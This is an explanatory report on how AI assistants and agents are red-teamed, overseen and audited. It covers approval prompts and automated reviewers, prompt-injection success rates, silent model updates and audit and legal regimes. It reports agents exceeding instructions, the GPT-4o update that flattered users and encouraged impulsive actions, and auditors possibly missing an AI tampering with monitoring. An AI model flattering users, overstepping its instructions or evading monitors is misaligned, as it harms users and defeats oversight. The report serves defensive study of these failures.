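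Plain summaries are more reliable if ordinary software, not the model, produces them by reading the amount, recipient or affected files from the request the agent is about to send. A summary written by the model can repeat the model's mistake. But accurate wording alone doesn't prevent mistaken approvals. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language and gave the relevant amount, recipient or data, and people in the first group still approved 40% of the excess actions.

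A clearer display can even make people too confident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record that a browser agent shows its user. Twelve participants found errors faster with the new design, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident than with the old one. With so few participants, a moderate improvement in accuracy could easily have gone undetected, but the rise in confidence is a reason not to judge a display by how users feel about it.

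Undo lets people judge an action's result instead of predicting it from an approval prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. But undo works only if the user notices the damage, and Dissanayake's participants were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they missed a hidden fault. Undo also can't reverse a leak of private data.

Spending limits cap the loss even when nobody is paying attention, but published trials of them are hard to find. The limits have to be low to prevent small abuses. A $50 limit on each purchase would have allowed both the lounge pass and the $12 travel insurance that Yan's assistant tried to buy.

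Automated review has the best results so far. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89.0%). The human testers had caught six of the 116 it let through, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total only to 89.6%. People might read more carefully, though, if they saw fewer prompts.

The automated reviewer does worse when an agent tries to help but exceeds its instructions. In an earlier test on 52 real actions of this kind, it missed 17% (95% confidence interval roughly 9% to 30%). It wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic warned that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems. It also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This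 result is encouraging but less conclusive, because users chose their own mode and the two groups may have been doing different work.

Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection. The attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 19% of attempts with full access and 5.8% with OpenAI's automated reviewer. None succeeded against the latest Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the test gives little evidence of how much protection auto mode's reviewer adds.

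### Why attackers make poor test users

A red teamer who has planted a harmful request knows that one of the approval prompts is dangerous, so she reads each one closely and will probably reject the bad one. A customer has no such warning and is thinking about her trip or her code, so the red teamer's result overstates the second factor.

Ordinary participants can also become unrepresentative if researchers alert them to risks. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked people about their privacy concerns beforehand and attached a warning to every permission question. That may suit a study of people's considered preferences, but it would inflate an estimate of how often they notice danger. *SusBench* (2025) avoided this by adding manipulative offers and pop-ups to shopping websites without telling participants. Afterwards, 25 of 29 people said they had believed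 the manipulations came from the websites.

A red team can recruit customers, give them ordinary work and plant one harmless imitation of a dangerous request after many genuine prompts. A second planted request may make people suspicious, so each participant provides only one result and the study needs a large sample. With 100 participants and a true rejection rate of 14%, the measured rate could easily fall between 7% and 21%. The team should tell participants the purpose afterwards, and no approval should trigger a real payment or deletion.

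### Protection or a transfer of blame

Supporters of approval prompts value them for more than catching attacks. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) argues that oversight keeps an agent's actions in line with what its user wants, and recommends confirmation for high-impact actions such as payments. Tang's participants also wanted to make financial decisions themselves, which they could not do if a company replaced every prompt with automated review.

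Critics reply that an approval prompt can make the user responsible for a decision she had little chance of getting right. Tang and colleagues warn that, without clear rules on liability, responsibility falls on the users "least able to manage the risk". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues say the usual summaries of an agent's steps create "an illusion of accountability". Yan's results somewhat support this criticism, since participants felt highly in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the least.

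The two sides are partly describing different approval prompts. Someone who is occasionally asked to approve spending $400 at a named shop can make a real decision, but someone approving her hundredth unreadable command is mainly creating a record that she agreed. A company whose own experiment found that people approve 86% of dangerous commands can hardly treat that approval as informed consent. Automated review shifts more of the decision to the company, but doesn't by itself settle who bears the loss when the reviewer is wrong.

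*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) distinguishes between a control that a company documents and one that changes an outcome. By that standard, a company that lists an approval prompt among its product's safeguards would also have to publish how many harmful actions triggered a prompt and how many of those actions its customers refused.

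## Repeated tests across clients, regions and updates

Even a careful test of a live assistant covers only the version the tester used. Suppose a company offers its assistant on four clients (a website, a desktop program and two phone apps), in five regions, on three subscription plans, in ten languages and in six modes, such as text, voice and file upload. That gives 4 × 5 × 3 × 10 × 6 = 3,600 configurations. At five minutes each, a tester would need 300 hours to try one attack once in every configuration, and the company might well change the product before she finished.

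### Testing every pair

Pairwise testing is a standard way to reduce this number. The tester picks configurations so that every setting appears at least once with every setting of every other factor. Voice mode, for instance, must appear with all ten languages, all five regions and so on. The example contains 299 pairs of settings, and each test covers ten of them. The languages and modes alone form 60 pairs, and each test can cover only one of them, so the plan needs at least 60 tests.

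NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* explains why testing every pair of factors works fairly well for ordinary software. One or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more. But NIST warns that testing every pair is not enough. Suppose an assistant shows the wrong crisis hotline only when someone in Ireland speaks Polish in voice mode. A 60-test plan will include Polish in voice mode, Polish in Ireland and voice mode in Ireland, but these may be in three separate tests that all pass. There are 300 combinations of language, mode and region, so 60 tests can cover at most a fifth of them. NIST recommends covering combinations of four to six factors for strong assurance, and says it has not seen a failure that needed more than six.

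A language model's answers vary from run to run, so testers also have to repeat each of the 60 tests, which offsets much of the saving.

The bug that made Claude Code forgetful depended on both an idle session and the way Claude Code's handling of past context, the API and the model's extended reasoning interacted. Anthropic says the bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and its staff's own use of the product.

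### Settings that testers cannot choose

Real products may also treat older accounts differently from new ones, companies run experiments on some of their users, and many products choose the model automatically. If accounts can be new or old, in or out of one experiment, and served by any of three models, the 3,600 configurations become 43,200. The minimum for pairwise testing is still 60 in theory, because languages and modes have the most settings. But an outsider can't carry out the plan, because she can't choose the experiment group or the model and often can't see which she was given.

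Even Anthropic's own engineers found the Claude Code bug hard to reproduce, partly because of an unrelated experiment that was running only inside the company. A separate change to how the program displayed the model's reasoning also hid the bug in most command-line sessions. The three faulty changes affected different users at different times, so the complaints at first looked like normal variation in feedback.

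OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two ways the model can change during a test. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit for GPT-5.4 Thinking got the smaller GPT-5.4 mini instead, so a red team that sent hundreds of requests in an afternoon could have ended up testing the wrong model. OpenAI also retired GPT-5.1 that month and continued its existing conversations on newer models. A red team that started a conversation with GPT-5.1 in February and finished it in late March would therefore have tested two models.

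### Grok at four dates

Repeating a test can reveal changes that a single test would miss. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* covers versions of Grok, GPT, Claude and Gemini on four dates between October 2025 and February 2026. The researchers asked each model to rate the scientific credibility of a statement from 0 to 100. The statement moved from accepted ideas about evolution to the unsupported conclusion that migration and mixing weaken a population's solidarity. On all four dates, every model correctly rated two control statements, one well established and one long refuted, so any changes in the main score didn't come from a general loss of scientific knowledge.

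Grok's average scores changed the most.

| Dates | Model | API | Web |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October–3 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 33.2 |
| 8–11 November 2025 | Grok 4 | 24.8 | 71.0 |
| 23–24 November 2025 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 71.7 |
| 14–15 February 2026 | Grok 4.1 Fast | 75.0 | 5.5 |

In the first round, Grok's web scores ranged from 10 to 92. In the second, they were all between 70 and 75, while the API average hadn't moved. The paper says the change happened overnight, but the researchers can't date it that precisely because they have no data for the days between the two rounds. They link it to a post about new system prompts that Elon Musk shared on 7 November. A change of model would also fit the results, because Grok 4 Fast, a different model, scored 70 in all 20 of its API runs later that month. xAI published no explanation.

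The February gap of 75 against 5.5 is also hard to interpret. The 5.5 is an average of 15 web runs, of which 13 gave a score of 0 and the others gave 40 and 42. The researchers think Grok was malfunctioning, partly because the zeros came without reasons. That is weak evidence, since they had told the model to give only a number. A run in which Grok answered 40 and then added a 0 is better evidence. Whether or not Grok was malfunctioning, someone who tested only the API would have seen no change since November.

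The gaps for other companies were smaller, and sometimes the API average was higher and sometimes the web average was. In February, for example, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web.

Some models refused to rate the statement, which the researchers consider the most defensible response, and later versions stopped refusing. Claude Opus 4.1 refused in all 15 web runs in November, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave the statement a score of 15 in February. The researchers did not test Claude Opus 4.5, the version in between, on the web, so they can't tell whether the change came with 4.5 or 4.6. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in 3 of 20 API runs in February, and its successor refused in none of 20. If the two versions were equally likely to refuse, all three refusals would come from the older one about 12% of the time. The evidence of a change is stronger if November's results are included,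 because GPT-5.1 Chat refused 6 times out of 20 that month. A model can also reject the statement by giving it a low score, so a version that stops refusing isn't necessarily less safe.

The study used one contested claim and small web samples, and none of its requests were for anything dangerous. It shows that a product's answers can change sharply without notice, but not how often that happens or whether safeguards against other harms changed too.

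### Monitoring for silent updates

A silent update is a change to a live product that the company doesn't announce, or that leaves the visible version name the same. Detecting one requires regular tests with fixed inputs. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, built a system that prompts models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and counts refusals. It runs every two weeks and always uses the same version of each page, so edits to Wikipedia can't affect the results.

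Overall refusal rates were low, from 1.2% for GPT-5 to 3.9% for GPT-4.1, but the rates for some topics changed abruptly. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate on a topic about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20%. OpenAI had announced neither change. The counts behind these percentages are small, and the rise for abortion came from just two pages.

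Dai and colleagues therefore sent GPT-4.1 some requests 100 times each after its refusals on abortion had also risen. It refused the page "History of abortion" every time and never refused an unrelated control page, "Skilled worker". It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks. A page with a 75% refusal rate still gets through one check in four, so a single check before and after an update can show a change that didn't happen or miss one that did. The researchers conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased, but they have no 100-run results from before the increase to compare against. Such results would have been much better evidence.

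*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a cheaper and more sensitive method. A language model gives every possible next piece of text a probability, and some APIs reveal the highest ones. The researchers send the letter "x" every hour and record these probabilities. The values fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare the averages of two consecutive sets of 24 readings and flag only unusually large differences. In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Checking one API every hour would cost about 14 cents a year.

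Over more than four months, the researchers monitored 189 API endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes were spread evenly, about 35% of endpoints would change at least once during a six-month audit. None of the suspected changes was to an OpenAI endpoint. But OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, during the monitoring, so a stable API doesn't mean the app is stable.

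The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and it doesn't work on consumer apps because they don't show the probabilities it needs. It could not have detected the three faulty system prompts that users of Grok on X received in 2025. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only the model's answers as data, but it requires control over the sampling settings, which apps rarely give users.

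### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

Companies can also overlook the effects of their own updates. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway.

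OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an experiment seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, and the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It released the update because of the positive results, despite the testers' doubts, and now calls that the wrong decision.

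The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One trained the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery. This is another reason to test changes in combination, although in this case a test of the complete update missed the problem because it didn't measure flattery.

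By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, and the restoration took about 24 hours. In less than a week, ChatGPT users had been given the old model, the new one, the new one with a different system prompt, and the old one again, all called GPT-4o. A red team that recorded only "GPT-4o, April 2025" could not tell which of these it had tested.

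### Differences by language, country, age and plan

The best evidence on language comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested DeepSeek's API in English and Chinese. It refused 2.5% of the English pages and 2.7% of the Chinese ones. On topics that are politically sensitive in China, it refused about 31% in both languages, but the subjects it refused most often differed. In English they were freedom of speech and liberalism in China, and in Chinese they were the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. A red team that compared only the totals would have missed this difference.

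*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) found that when a question doesn't mention a country, the language it is asked in (English or Chinese) influences which country's institutions the answer assumes. A tenant in London who asks about her rights in Chinese, without naming the country, could get advice based on the wrong country's law. The study did not look at whether users notice or act on such answers.

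There is less evidence about differences between countries. X announced that limits on Grok's image editing would vary with local law, but the announcement doesn't show that the limits work. A tester can't reliably simulate another country by rerouting her internet connection, because the company may also check her phone number, payment card or app store. Local testers with ordinary accounts give more reliable results.

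Age settings are difficult to test because many products guess a user's age. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) notes that major developers use these guesses to decide which safeguards apply. Its experiments suggest that a model's yes-or-no answer about whether a speaker is a child may not match the age it gives when asked how old the speaker is. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) ran more than 32,000 simulated conversations with 18 chatbot APIs, about half of them with an added instruction that the user was aged 13 to 17 and needed extra care. This design can show how a chatbot responds when told that the user is a teenager, but not whether the app would have recognised her as one. A test of the whole product would compare an account registered to a teenager, an adult's account, and an account with an adult's birth date whose user writes like a teenager.

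Differences between subscription plans are easier to see. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, it offered the model only on paid plans, so a red team that tested it through paid accounts would not have been testing what most people could use for free.

### Identifying what was tested

Testers can't freeze a live product, but they can keep records that let others work out which version they used.

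| Record | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Start and end time of every conversation, with the time zone | An announced update between two results |
| The account's plan, country, language, stated age, creation date and memory settings | A difference between accounts |
| Device, app version and any model name on the screen | A difference between clients or models |
| Answers to fixed reference prompts before and after each batch | A silent update during the batch |
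| Screen recordings | Copying mistakes, and warnings or errors missing from the text |

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* used two accounts for each web service, in different browsers, and saved screenshots. Screenshots preserve details that a table of scores would lose, such as Grok giving two answers in one run.

A reference prompt that the assistant always answers is a useful control, but it will reveal only a drastic change. A borderline prompt that the assistant refuses about half the time is more sensitive, provided the testers repeat it. With 20 runs before an update and 20 after, they would usually detect a rise in refusals from 50% to 90% but miss a rise from 50% to 65%. Testers should also keep some reference prompts private, because a company could train its model on published ones.

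If the reference answers change halfway through a test, the testers should analyse the two halves separately. The same applies when comparing the app with the API, where a change at one endpoint over two months reversed the balance between ChatGPT-5's harmful and helpful behaviour.

### What developers could disclose

Red teams could avoid much of this investigation if companies published complete change logs. OpenAI now publishes dated notes on changes to ChatGPT's models, and some are very useful. According to one, OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. Other entries mention only better style and quality, so a red team can't tell from them whether to repeat its safety tests.

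Release notes can also arrive too late for testers. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on answers in two settings, and accidentally reduced it in a third, Extended. It corrected the mistake on 4 February and explained it in a note that day. Anyone who tested the Extended setting between those dates got less reasoning than before under the same label.

Developers have given reasons for saying little about model updates. Ted Sanders of OpenAI said that developers often don't know exactly what training will produce and don't want to give "false confidence with a shallow story" (quoted in Willison, 2024). The Decoder reported that OpenAI wanted to describe an earlier GPT-4o update in more detail but lacked good methods for measuring and explaining changes in behaviour. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four API providers about suspected changes, two said they could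 not share details and two did not reply. Companies may also worry that a detailed log would help attackers or competitors.

These are good reasons not to publish every detail, but they don't justify leaving out the date. A company can report that it changed its phone app's system prompt on Tuesday without predicting the effects or revealing the text. Approved researchers could get more detail under a confidentiality agreement.

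Companies could also offer test accounts that stay on one version for a few months, and disclose which model, system prompt and experiments apply to them. Red teams could then repeat an attack without an update affecting the results. But keeping old versions running costs money, and the test accounts would gradually stop resembling the ones customers use. A company could also make the test accounts safer than ordinary ones. Researchers would therefore need both kinds of account, and could run the same reference prompts on each to see when the responses diverge.

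After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised to release risky changes gradually and have more of its staff use the exact public version. A gradual release limits the damage from a bad update, but until it is complete, two customers opening the same app on the same day may be using different versions.

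## What a red-team exercise can certify

One reproduced failure proves that a product can fail. When a red team finds nothing, either the product doesn't have the failures they looked for or the testers missed them. Buyers and regulators want to know how much evidence a clean result provides, and this question has an exact answer for one kind of test.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails in a share p of conversations, and a tester checks n conversations chosen independently and at random. The chance that none contains a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the tester finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, all n conversations would be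 free of failures less than 5% of the time.

A run of 300 conversations with no failures therefore bounds the failure rate at 1%, and a run of 3,000 bounds it at 0.1%. Popular products need much lower rates. ChatGPT's users send billions of messages a day, according to Wang and colleagues, so a failure that affects one message in a million would still occur thousands of times a day.

Bounding a failure rate at one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. In their comparison of apps and APIs, Wang and colleagues sent at most 150 queries every three hours to respect the companies' limits and avoid looking like a bot. That is 1,200 a day, so three million would take 2,500 days, or almost seven years. A hundred testers using separate accounts at the same pace could finish in 25 days, if the company allowed it.

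Someone would also have to grade three million answers, and the rule holds only if the grader recognises every failure. If the grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles from 3/n to 6/n. Even with a grader who catches them all, a single failure in the sample raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

### Why red-team attempts don't fit the rule

The rule requires a random sample of what it is used to describe. A company could draw one from its own logs, with users' permission, and estimate how often ordinary customers get harmful answers.

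Red teamers choose their attempts, so their success rate doesn't show how often customers run into a failure. Their attempts also tend to resemble one another. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) describes testers with limited time who kept returning to the same risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. If 1,000 prompts are ten variations on each of 100 ideas, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. If none of them succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is then closer to 3% than to 0.3%, and it applies only to the kinds of ideas the team had.

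Attackers don't choose prompts at random either. They reword a request after each refusal, and when one version works, they can reuse it or post it online. A request that one person in a million would have thought of then works for everyone who copies it. Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite a theoretical result that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. This makes a failure rate of exactly zero unlikely, but the result applies to the model alone, so a filter might still stop the output.

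The product also changes during the test. If a company updates its app every month, a tester who sends 1,200 queries a day gets about 36,000 trials of each version, enough for a bound of one in 12,000. Adding up seven years of trials would give an average over more than 80 versions, nearly all of them obsolete.

### The argument from a passed exercise

Anyone who calls a product safe because it passed a red-team exercise relies on five premises:

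- **Scope:** The exercise covered every serious harm and every part of the product that could cause it.
- **Skill:** The testers were as good at finding failures as the people who will attack the product.
- **Effort:** The testers worked for long enough to find any serious failure.
- **Access:** The testers could reach everything that attackers and customers can reach.
- **Stability:** Customers use the same product that the testers examined.

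If all five were true, the conclusion would follow, at least for failures that anyone is likely to find. But each faces a serious objection, and the best reply usually involves claiming less.

No real exercise tests for everything. Feffer and colleagues found that every exercise they studied covered a limited set of weaknesses, and they note that a method for finding hateful text may not reveal that a model writes phishing emails. Parts that pass separately can also fail together, as the two ChatGPT apps did when one misdirected the other. A pass for named harms on named surfaces is still useful to a buyer if the report lists what the team left out, but it does not support the general claim that the product is safe.

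Testers may also find nothing because they lack skill. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, note that the effectiveness of red teaming depends on who does it. This is less of a problem because most attackers are not experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed designed to get past a phishing detector. The attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. A competent red team should find the flaws such attackers would find, though perhaps not those a government's hackers would. The company can check the team's skill by planting known flaws in a test copy of the product. A team that finds only four out of ten has probably missed some real flaws too, although planted flaws may be easier or harder to find.

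Attackers have more time than testers. In the exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied, members of the public spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two of the longer exercises lasted six or seven months. But finding nothing is still informative. If a team works for 600 person-days without finding a severe failure, and discoveries come at a constant rate, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/600, or one discovery per 200 person-days. This would be reassuring for a product that few people want to attack. But if 1,000 equally skilled people each spent a day attacking it, the bound would allow for an average of five successes.

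Brundage and colleagues report that most outside testers have only the access of an ordinary user, so they can't tell whether a filter stopped an attack or the model refused it. That access is still the right kind for finding out what a customer can do, and the company can add to it. If the company lets testers switch off the filters, they can see what would happen if an attacker got past the filters. They still need to test with the filters on, because that is the product people use.

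Stability is the hardest premise to defend. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading "within days or weeks". They call changes to the layers around an unchanged model "configuration drift". They suggest that a certificate should state the conditions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them changes. This would work if the company reported its changes honestly and everyone agreed on which ones mattered. They concede that no such agreement exists yet.

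A red-team exercise lets the defender say that a particular team, with stated access and effort, did not find certain failures in a particular version of the product. That claim is true and useful, but much weaker than saying the product is safe.

### "Security theater"

Feffer and colleagues think public discussion of red teaming often omits these qualifications. They examined six exercises, on Bing Chat, GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Claude and a group of models at the hacker conference DEF CON, and surveyed 104 research papers. All six exercises uncovered problematic behaviour, but none led a company to withhold the model. Only three produced public examples of the testers' findings. Companies often described their repairs too vaguely for outsiders to tell whether the problems had been fixed.

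The researchers conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them. They worry that red teaming could become an "approval-stamping process", in which a company cites the exercise as assurance without saying what it found or fixed.

Feffer and colleagues criticise how companies and governments use red teaming, but they also found that all six exercises revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic tests seemed to have missed. Their evidence comes from public reports on early models, and the companies may have fixed more than they disclosed. A company can also reasonably release a model after fixing its serious flaws, so the lack of cancelled launches is weaker evidence than the lack of detail about repairs.

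An old warning from computer security is that red teaming "is not an audit", and that people who treat it as one may share less about possible weaknesses. Certification could make this worse, because an engineer whose launch depends on a pass has a reason not to tell the testers where to look. A company could avoid some of this conflict by letting its red team search freely, then asking a different group to verify specific claims about the repaired product.

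### Raising the cost of an attack

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft call guaranteed safety unrealistic. They borrow their aim from computer security, where defenders try to make a successful attack cost more than the attacker would gain. Repeated rounds of attack and repair can raise the cost, as can laws that punish attackers or require better security. The team hopes that engineers will contain prompt injection as they have largely contained the buffer overflow, a software flaw common in the early 2000s. In January 2025, though, the team still considered most models cheap to jailbreak.

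Suppose a scam earns $500 and takes $50 worth of effort to set up with a jailbroken assistant. If a repair raises the effort to $5,000, most scammers will give up. But a scammer who finds a new jailbreak for $5,000 can sell it to 100 others for $50 each, making the scam profitable again. A red team should therefore report how long it took to find an attack and, separately, how much effort it takes to repeat. Raising the effort may not deter attackers who care little about money, such as a stalker who wants to read one person's email.

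For failures that ordinary users run into by accident, the right measure is how often the product fails in ordinary conversations, and the rule of three can help put an upper bound on that rate. A product needs this measurement as well as the cost of an attack, because it can be expensive to attack and still fail its ordinary users, or the reverse.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors verify companies' safety claims using confidential information. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence to place in an audit. They also give their own rough cost estimates.

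| Level | Typical length and cost | Example of a conclusion | What auditors may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Three weeks of API tests produced no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that are hard to bring out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | The auditors reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
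| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | The auditors can see all major training runs and deployments | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Hardware records confirm that the company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

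In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They recommended it as a minimum for the most capable AI systems in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

The levels are useful because auditors who use them must say what they took on trust. At AAL-1 they accept most of the company's statements without checking them, while at AAL-2 they check that the model they are examining is the one customers get.

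The scheme suits finished products less well. At AAL-1, auditors typically work through an API, though they can switch safety filters on and off. The paired tests of apps and APIs suggest that these auditors could miss failures that occur only in the app. The higher levels mainly widen the audit from one system to the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. Brundage and colleagues have a good reason for this, because a company may offer its safest product for inspection while a riskier one goes unexamined. But auditors examining a whole company could still give very little attention to, say, the voice mode of a phone app.

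The paper is a proposal and has no results showing that higher levels prevent more harm. Some of its authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, and would benefit if audits became common.

### What the law asks for

Laws in California and New York require developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones, to assess serious risks and publish how they manage those risks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with these laws, and contrasts this self-reporting with a new Illinois law requiring independent verification.

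Illinois's SB 315 became law in July 2026. Its audit requirement covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, these developers must hire an independent auditor every year. A first violation of the law can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

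Under Illinois's AI safety law, the auditor checks the developer's compliance (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must publish a safety framework that covers subjects such as catastrophic risks, computer security and outside evaluations, and must report on new or substantially changed models before deploying them (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). A developer could therefore pass by running the tests it promised, even if better testers would have found a serious flaw.

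MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says that the three state laws focus narrowly on frontier models and the most severe harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Everyday failures in an app would normally fall outside that focus, such as an assistant that fails to tell an injured user to see a doctor or leaks a builder's files.

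The EU's rules go further in some respects. The AI Act's ban on nudification tools can apply to a finished app or website. Brundage and colleagues found that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI partly covers harms such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm, which the California and New York laws omit. But a developer that tested only the bare model could miss these harms even if its risk assessment included them.

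The US has been slower to agree on how to test whole products. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, called for red-teaming guidelines, and NIST then asked the public for comments. Feffer and colleagues report that even companies with red-teaming experience wanted concrete guidance, and that OpenAI and Mozilla were among those who recommended testing both the model and the system around it. California's frontier AI law requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national standards into their safety frameworks, which could give NIST's guidance some legal weight.

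Two California laws signed in September 2026 come closer to covering products. SB 813 creates a scheme for approving "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of an "AI system or model". The word "system" is broad enough to include an app with its filters and tools. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the approval criteria (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). An organisation may charge the company it assesses, but the fee can't depend on the result.

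California will approve auditors, but it won't certify products. SB 813 doesn't require any company to be audited, and the agency must state publicly that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system. If someone sues over harm caused by AI, an audit that followed the approved standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. This is sensible because a court can give weight to a careful audit of the version that caused the harm, and very little to an old audit of a different version.

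The other law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, as CIO Dive reported. The California Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's (2025) analysis of an earlier draft describes a register for auditors of AI "systems or models". Buyers can use a register to find an auditor, but not to check whether a given audit included the app they use.

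### Private certificates

A company can also buy a certificate that no law requires. Its value depends on the standard behind it. An information-security certificate, for example, concerns how an organisation protects its data, so a certified company's assistant could still flatter users into bad decisions.

AI certificates could copy the ongoing requirements attached to these certificates. Brundage and colleagues point out that certified organisations have to maintain their security controls continuously and correct weaknesses as conditions change. A one-time certificate for an assistant would give buyers no such assurance after the next update.

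The company being assessed usually pays for the assessment and often chooses who does it. Even with a fixed fee, an auditor may hope a favourable report will bring more work. Brundage and colleagues say this arrangement has caused recurring problems in other industries. They want researchers to develop other ways of paying auditors, and in the meantime they recommend disclosing financial ties and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around for lenient terms. Buyers can protect themselves a little by asking to see the report behind a certificate, because a badge on a website doesn't show what the auditor left out.

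### A model statement of findings

Feffer and colleagues want every red-team report to give at least the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set in advance, what the company did about the findings, and what other tests the product has had. A statement about a live product also has to include the version tested and when the findings expire.

The following example statement is about an imaginary assistant called Larch. Before the exercise, the testers and the company agreed on what would count as a severe failure. The company also supplied 6,000 randomly chosen customer conversations, with permission, so that the testers could estimate how often ordinary use goes wrong. The statement reports that estimate separately from the results of the attacks.

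| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Version | Larch 4 on the web and in version 8.2 of the phone app, on paid adult accounts in the UK. The company confirmed in writing that the model, system prompt and filters stayed the same throughout. |
| Dates | Testing ran from 10 to 28 May 2027. Answers to fixed reference prompts showed no sign of an update. |
| Surfaces | Typed text, photos, PDFs and English voice mode. |
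| Effort | Six testers spent 90 person-days on 4,200 attempts, based on 310 distinct ideas. They had customer accounts and could see which filter had acted. The company paid a fixed fee. |
| Failures | The testers reproduced 14 failures, two of them severe. In the worst, hidden text in a PDF changed the assistant's advice in 9 of 40 attempts. The company reported 11 repairs. The testers repeated those attacks on a repaired test copy, and one still worked. |
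| Ordinary use | The testers found no severe failures in the 6,000 conversations, all from the tested version. The 95% upper bound is 0.05% of conversations, or about 0.06% if the graders catch only 80% of severe failures. |
| Exclusions | The testers did not examine memory, connected apps, image generation, teenagers' accounts or other languages. They make no claim about these, or about attackers with more time or skill. |
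| Expiry | The findings describe the version before repairs and expire on 26 August 2027. They expire sooner if the company changes the model, system prompt, tools or filters, including when it releases the repairs to customers. The repaired version needs its own statement. |
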